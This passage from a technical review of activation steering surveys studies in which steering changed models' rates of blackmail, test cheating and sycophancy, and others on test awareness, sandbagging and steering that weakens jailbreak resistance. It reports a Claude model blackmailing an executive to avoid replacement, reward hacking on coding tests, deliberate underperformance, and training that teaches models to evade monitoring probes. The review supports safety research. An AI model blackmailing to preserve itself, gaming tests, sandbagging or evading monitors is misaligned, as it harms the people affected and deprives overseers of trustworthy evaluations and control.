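If the direction controlled betting, steering towards "paper" and towards "realised" should have moved bets in opposite directions. The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how risky a slot machine it would choose. That rating rose with steering towards "paper" and fell with the strongest steering towards "realised", but by less than 0.1 on average. Steered answers also often broke the required format. When the researchers steered towards "paper", 222 of 648 answers did not contain exactly the two numbers requested.

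Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks whether a loss is realised but isn't connected to the choice of bet. However, when they asked the model to classify each situation as realised or paper, steering raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. That check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering hardly changes the model's judgement of whether a loss is realised, its failure to change the bets reveals little about how the model chooses them. The researchers steered only at the last token and at one layer, so a stronger intervention may be possible.

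It is also unclear whether this concept influences Gemma's bets. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection barely correlated with the difference in bets (0.07). If the concept doesn't influence the bets, even perfect control over it wouldn't change them.

### Emotion concepts, blackmail and sycophancy

Emotion concepts influence what a model does under pressure. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, without naming it. To get the vector for an emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

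In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. It can either admit this or cheat, and researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*. The table gives results for the blackmail scenario and one coding task, with vectors scaled to 5% of the typical length of an activation.

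| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model towards and away from "desperate" on seven coding tasks, using 10% of the typical length in both directions. The rate of cheating was about 5% when they steered away from it and about 70% when they steered towards it. The effects are large for such small changes, and they reverse when the steering is reversed. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail. There were only six versions, but this is evidence that the model's own variation along the direction contributes to the behaviour.

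Steering towards "calm" also made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". Steering away from any of the three reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. When one user wrote that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely offered ordinary explanations, such as coincidence. With the "loving" vector at 10%, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "calm" reduced by 10%, it swore at the user and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist. A developer who used the "calm" vector to prevent blackmail could therefore make the model worse at correcting a user's delusion.

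Strong steering sometimes replaced one kind of misbehaviour with another. As the researchers increased the strength of the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at 2.5% and then declined. At 10%, the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and so didn't count as blackmail. Judged by blackmail rate alone, the model would look safer at 10% than at 2.5%.

Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is positive or negative. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed few moral reservations. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods in Anthropic's *System Card*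 (2026). An emotion that reduces one kind of misconduct in one model may therefore increase another kind in a different model.

In one experiment, the relationship between an emotion vector's activity and the model's preferences did predict how adding the vector changed those preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and measured how active each emotion vector was on each activity. They then added 35 of the vectors, one at a time, to the descriptions of half the activities. Vectors that were more active on the preferred activities, such as "blissful", made activities more attractive when added, while "hostile" was less active on the preferred activities and made activities less attractive. The correlation between the two measures was 0.85, but it compared vectors for different concepts, not different directions for the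 same concept. The vectors here were ten times as long as those in the table.

### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises that it is being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues had to run the blackmail scenario on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised tests so readily that it did not blackmail anyone. Researchers can use steering to investigate what such a model would do if it did not recognise the scenario as a test.

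*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that subtracting a vector for test awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests from 0% to 8%. The model may have stopped treating the scenarios as tests, or the intervention may have weakened its restraint in some other way. Subtracting other vectors with equally large side effects would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic also suppressed representations of test awareness when it assessed Mythos Preview before release.

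A related problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features for test awareness was moderately successful at recovering the hidden ability. It also reports that steering along linear probes had minimal effect, even though the probes reliably detected test awareness.

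Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models represent about being tested with what they say about it. In each model, they found a direction by taking the mean difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, which framed the same task as coming from a real user or from an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a prompt's value along the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

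They then steered four of the models towards the "evaluator" side. Another language model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of test awareness).

| Model | Largest rise in the average rating |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | irregular, with many empty answers |

Steering the other way did not reliably lower the rating, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored 0. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about suppressing test awareness, which is what safety testers want to do. Heidari and colleagues also used vectors up to the average length of an activation, 20 times the relative strength that changed the rate of blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. Steering this strong may make a model write about tests just as strong steering towards "lying" produced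 words like "thieves". The ratings measure only what the models wrote about tests, so the models' safety behaviour might not have changed.

### Where steering worked and where it did not

Steering had its largest effects on choices that the model already made some of the time, so responsiveness seems to matter for whole answers as well as for single tokens. The "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, multiplying the odds by about 9. The same factor would raise a behaviour from 1% to 8%, or from 0.1% to 0.9%. Low responsiveness would also explain why steering towards "unknown" replaced many uncertain errors but few confident errors, in which the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

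A direction that is useful for steering must also represent something that affects the model's choice. Desperation makes blackmail more likely in the human stories that models learn from, and the desperation vector was more active when Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to blackmail. In Gemma, there was no sign that interpreting a loss as realised affected the size of the bet. Whether an answer is correct depends on many separate inferences, and a direction that predicts correctness may not influence any of them.

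Some behaviours seem too broad to steer with a single direction. Honesty, for example, includes admitting ignorance, contradicting a mistaken user, refusing to cheat on a test and following the evidence to a true answer. Steering towards "unknown" helped with admitting ignorance in some cases but did not supply missing facts. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating but increased sycophancy. Nobody has ruled out a direction that improves all of these behaviours, but an improvement in one is poor evidence that the others will improve.

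These studies can't show how often steering with safety-relevant directions works, because the studies differ in too many ways. Sonnet 4.5 is a far more capable model than Gemma 3 4B or Ouro-RLTT, and the researchers who studied it had many emotions to choose from, whereas Walsh and Barkett tested one concept at one layer. The failed attempts might have turned out differently with a larger model or a wider search. The successes might also seem less impressive when compared with all the vectors that had little effect.

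## Criteria for choosing what to steer

Steering a model requires choosing a direction, a layer, token positions and a strength. Testing one direction at 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs, and someone has to score the answers from each. Developers therefore need quick measurements that predict which combinations will work.

### Detection accuracy

Detection accuracy takes almost no extra work to measure, because researchers can compute it from the activations they used to find the direction. It is a poor guide for choosing a steering direction within a layer, but a better one for choosing the layer.

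Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. At each of 22 layers, they computed the mean difference and the separation between the two classes along it. They then steered only at the layers with the highest separation. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that this recovered, across models and behaviours.

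| Activations used for the mean difference | Layer with the highest separation | Best of the top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answer | 83% | 97% |
| Written answer, average over its tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token before a written answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a written answer | 33% | 90% |

Trying three layers took 15 runs instead of 110, but this shortcut sometimes failed. When Hundia and colleagues used averages over answer tokens to steer Llama's written answers towards survival instinct, the best of the three layers scored 0.50, while the best layer overall scored 0.76.

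They also left out the layers before layer 10, where steering tends to work poorly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a trained probe with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, although steering at early layers had no effect. Separation can therefore help to choose among plausible layers, but other evidence is needed to identify them. A low separation score isn't a good reason to reject a direction either, as Gemma's mean differences showed.

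### Predicted effects

Attribution takes little compute and usually predicts the sign of an effect, but it is less reliable for large interventions and can miss redundant information. Candidates with tiny attributions can therefore be tested later, but they may still work. Capacity predicts how much the output will change, but not whether it will change as intended.

If a single word expresses the concept, the model's output matrix provides a test that takes even less compute. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies this matrix to each layer's activations and measures how often the correct next word ranks first at that layer. Across 24 two-way concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. The test needs one forward pass per prompt, about a thirtieth of the compute needed to search the layers of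 a 32-layer model.

Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two small models, though it stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. The test also failed for gender, where the accuracy was 0.50 but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. The paper attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But a probability of 0.4 is close to the point where steering should shift it most easily, so the cause probably lies elsewhere.

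*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that an SAE feature's steerability depends on how closely other features in the dictionary cluster around its direction. How often features are active together did not reliably predict steerability.

### Causal mediation on whole responses

No single next word expresses sycophancy or a writing style, so researchers need a score for the whole answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, start with pairs of prompts such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by the same question. They record the model's own answers, $r_o$ to the original prompt $p_o$ and $r_c$ to the contrasting one. They then rerun the original prompt, replace one attention head's output $z$ with its value $z_c$ from the contrasting run, and compare the log-probabilities of the two recorded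 answers:

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c)$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score can reflect a behaviour that affects many words slightly. Patching every attention head separately is slow, but a gradient approximation scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

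Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads this way in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and writing in verse. They steered the top-ranked heads by adding a mean difference, substituting an average activation or using a trained adapter. They counted an answer as a success only if a language-model judge gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

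| How they ranked the heads | Success, all three steering methods | Success, mean difference only |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each head | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Gradient approximation | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| At random | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 | 0.41 |

These averages cover 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, many of which worked poorly. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Probes sometimes chose better heads than patching did. Using average activations to make Qwen write verse succeeded 45% of the time with heads chosen by probes, compared with 20% with heads chosen by patching.

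On new datasets, the success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse, but only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The sycophancy prompts may explain the lower rate. In one pair of prompts, the user says they love a haiku in the first and hate it in the second. Heads that carry the user's opinion would score highly, and steering them could make the model criticise the haiku because it treats the user as disliking it, which would still be sycophancy.

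Ranking attention heads isn't always necessary. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. In some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a chosen few.

### Measured effect at a fixed side effect

The most direct criterion is how much steering with each candidate changes the behaviour when all candidates are held to the same limit on side effects, as in the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker. It requires generating and scoring answers at several steering strengths, so it takes far more compute than calculating a gradient. It can mislead if side effects are measured only on neutral text but the damage appears in the answers.

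A test of steering can also mislead if its measure of success depends on the direction being tested. *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a method for training probes, counts steering as successful when the probe's probability reaches at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. Steering along the probe's direction met this criterion almost every time, but that is no evidence of a change in what the model writes.

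In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose judging interpretability methods by whether they allow successful interventions. They measure how often strengthening a feature makes the matching concept appear in the model's text, and how coherent the text remains. They test this on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco.

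In one study, probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy, but steering with them required much larger changes than steering with methods based on the output matrix. The two best output-matrix methods made the topic appear in roughly 50% and 60% of texts while coherence stayed close to normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any intervention. The test favoured the output-matrix methods, because success meant that a particular word appeared and these methods promote particular words. For religious language, gendered language and French, no intervention worked consistently, and prompting generally did better.

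Prompting should be the baseline for any steering method, although it can't replace steering in every case. For example, telling a model to ignore the possibility of a test won't show a developer how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

### Consistent sign and necessity

Steering can shift behaviour in the intended direction on average but in the opposite direction on some prompts. A researcher who has already steered many prompts and kept the result for each can check for these reversals with little extra work. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites evidence of such reversals to argue for evaluating candidate outcomes instead of assuming that a vector will work.

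Some steering vectors are inverted, meaning they point the wrong way on most prompts, and researchers can often identify them before generating any text. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* describes a score based on activations at the last token of the question. It relies on the fact that adding an inverted vector makes later activations look as though the concept is absent, whereas a normal vector makes it look present. The score distinguished inverted from normal vectors with an AUROC of 0.91 on multiple-choice questions. Reversing the sign can't repair a vector whose effect varies from prompt to prompt, because the vector would then fail on the prompts where it had worked.

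Another remedy is to vary the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute it from the current activation:

$$h' = h + (c^\top h + b)\,v$$

One method keeps the direction $v$ fixed and trains $c$ and $b$ on ten examples of the desired answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score on 11 tasks from 65% to 87%. But a random direction scored 72% with a trained strength and 32% with a fixed one. Much of the control evidently comes from $c$ and $b$, so success with this method is weak evidence that $v$ represents the concept.

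Necessity requires a separate ablation, and a direction can fail that test and still steer well.

### Specificity and unfamiliar situations

Steering can leave a model's general abilities intact and still damage a closely related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked the models' general abilities and whether the models still refused harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safeguards). The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B steered with a mean difference.

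| Measure | Without steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests like those used to find the direction | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Answers harmless requests from a harder dataset | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | −0.28 |

The share of safe answers to jailbreaks roughly halved, even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour. The drops in general knowledge and ordinary safety were not statistically significant, so the vector would have looked safe without the jailbreak test. All five steering methods they tried made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their explanation is that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so steering a model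 to answer harmless requests affects both.

Testing behaviour in unfamiliar situations takes many trials. One jailbreak test combined 25 attacks with 100 harmful requests, and a model that passed it could still fail against new attacks.

Broad benchmarks can also miss damage to narrower abilities. Hsu and colleagues found that steering towards one task barely affected general instruction following but sometimes harmed specialised tasks much more. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector intended for contradiction problems. When researchers applied it to every problem at a strength of 1.5 or more, performance on entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another) collapsed. Applying it only to contradiction problems removed the side effect on the original benchmark, but a deployed system would first have to identify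 those problems.

### Persistence

A vector that changes the first sentence of an answer may have no effect on the tenth. In Kirin's tests, the effect of an added direction lasted about 32 tokens. Brief steering is sometimes enough, because the model continues from what it has already written. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the last prompt token made a model begin with "Sorry" and then complete the refusal without further steering. In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short opening kept most of the control over harmful answers. Steering for longer added a little control but reduced general ability more.

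When behaviour has to change throughout a long answer, the effects of repeated edits to the activations can build up. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which editing the activation at every token made conversations incoherent after a few turns. Its own method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, and the effect did not fade as the answer went on. But 111 of its 120 test questions were school-level maths problems, so the result may not hold in long conversations or coding sessions.

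Training a model further can also make a vector less effective. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in one version of a model and applied them to another version. On base models, vectors from instruction-tuned versions gave 28% to 38% of the gain from the base model's own vectors, and vectors from maths-trained versions gave 32% in one case and 74% in another. These figures are for moving a vector back to the base model, while a developer usually needs to move one forward to a newly trained version. Recomputing mean differences after training takes little work, but repeating the behavioural tests that justify using them takes much more.

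### Steering and monitoring with the same representation

Steering interferes with any monitor that reads the same direction. If a probe has weights $w$, adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ changes its score at that layer by $\alpha\, w^\top v$, however the model behaves. One solution is to run the finished answer through the unsteered model and read the activations there. Hundia and colleagues used this to check whether individual answers showed the target behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation between the reading and the answers was 0.92 to 1.00 for three behaviours, but −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where the two classes were less well separated. On written answers, the method was unreliable because the results varied widely between models and behaviours.

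Whether the same direction can be used for both steering and monitoring depends on the concept and on how researchers find the direction. Hsu and colleagues found that directions taken from probes monitored their 11 concepts with 93% to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers. Directions learned by fine-tuning the model to produce the behaviour reached 68% to 74%, little better than random directions. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the same vectors for both purposes and notes that their sign matters only for steering.

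In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction both detected and changed the format of the output. For hallucination, the direction that steered the model detected hallucination with an AUROC of only about 0.7, compared with 1.000 for a separate detector. The angle between the detector and the steering direction did not predict whether one direction could do both, because the two were nearly perpendicular for both format and hallucination.

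Using a probe to train the model is riskier than steering along its direction, because training can teach the model to evade the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that readily answered harmful requests. Training against a fixed probe lowered the probe's score but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common, and a new probe trained afterwards still detected harmfulness about as well as before. The trained models did not always refuse harmful requests, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish".

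Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't train the model to evade a probe. But a developer who tries hundreds of vectors and keeps the one with the best probe score may select a vector that makes the probe inaccurate. Developers should therefore choose the vector without using the probe they monitor with, and recheck that probe's accuracy on steered answers.

### Representations worth finding anyway

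Bhalla and colleagues propose judging every representation by intervention, but this would undervalue some useful ones. Kirin's probe helped to select reliable answers, although steering did not make the model reason better. A monitor only has to predict behaviour in the conditions where people use it. A failed intervention can also help explain how a model makes decisions. For example, a model might represent whether a loss is realised but not use this information when it bets.

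Joshi and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the claim it can support. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, that supports the claim that they can be used to control refusal under the conditions tested, but not against new jailbreaks.

The right way to choose a representation to steer is to intervene on it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. A representation used for monitoring needs different tests, such as its rate of false alarms on new data.

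### A selection procedure

Cheap tests should come first, as long as developers use them mainly to decide what to test next.

1. Define the behaviour, the contexts that matter and the acceptable side effects. Check whether a prompt already does the job.
2. Compute mean differences at all plausible layers and keep the few layers with the best separation. If single words express the concept, apply the output matrix as well.
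3. Predict each candidate's effect from gradients on varied prompts. For behaviour spread over a whole answer, use causal mediation to find attention heads. Postpone candidates with tiny effects or a sign that keeps changing.
4. Steer with the remaining candidates at several strengths within the side-effect budget, and compare them with random directions that have equal side effects. Record the result for each prompt and read some of the answers. Add an ablation if the representation will also serve for monitoring or explanation.
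5. Test closely related behaviours, first on ordinary prompts and then on unfamiliar and adversarial ones.
6. Test long answers and conversations. Repeat the behavioural tests after any further training.

Step 3 can wrongly postpone a candidate that works only at high strength, so it is worth steering with a few low-scoring candidates too.

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of coding tasks, and a developer who wants to stop this has three candidate directions to steer along. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer will accept a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats on neutral text. The divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, and the log-odds of cheating fall in proportion to the strength.

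| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Fall in the log-odds of cheating at strength 1 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence at strength 1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Strength that uses up the budget | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cheating at that strength | 30% | 24% | 14% |
| Prompts on which cheating becomes less likely | 52% | 70% | 92% |
| Rise in sycophantic answers | 0 points | 9 points | 1 point |
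| Cheating on unfamiliar tasks, also 30% without steering | 30% | 28% | 18% |

The developer should choose C, although it is the worst at detecting cheating. A detects cheating almost perfectly but doesn't reduce it even at strength 10. B has the strongest effect and would cut cheating to 9% at strength 1, but with 25 times the permitted side effects. When its side effects are kept within the limit, B reduces cheating much less than C does, has the opposite effect on more prompts and makes the model more sycophantic.

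As long as the small-push approximations hold, a larger budget wouldn't change the ranking of the candidates. Quadrupling it would double the permitted strength of each one, so C would still lower the log-odds of cheating 3.3 times as much as B. B might still suit a researcher who needs a brief, strong push in an experiment and can discard damaged answers.

Before deploying C, the developer should examine the 8% of prompts where C doesn't help, in case they include the most serious kinds of cheating. A could serve as a monitor alongside C if it still detects cheating in steered answers.
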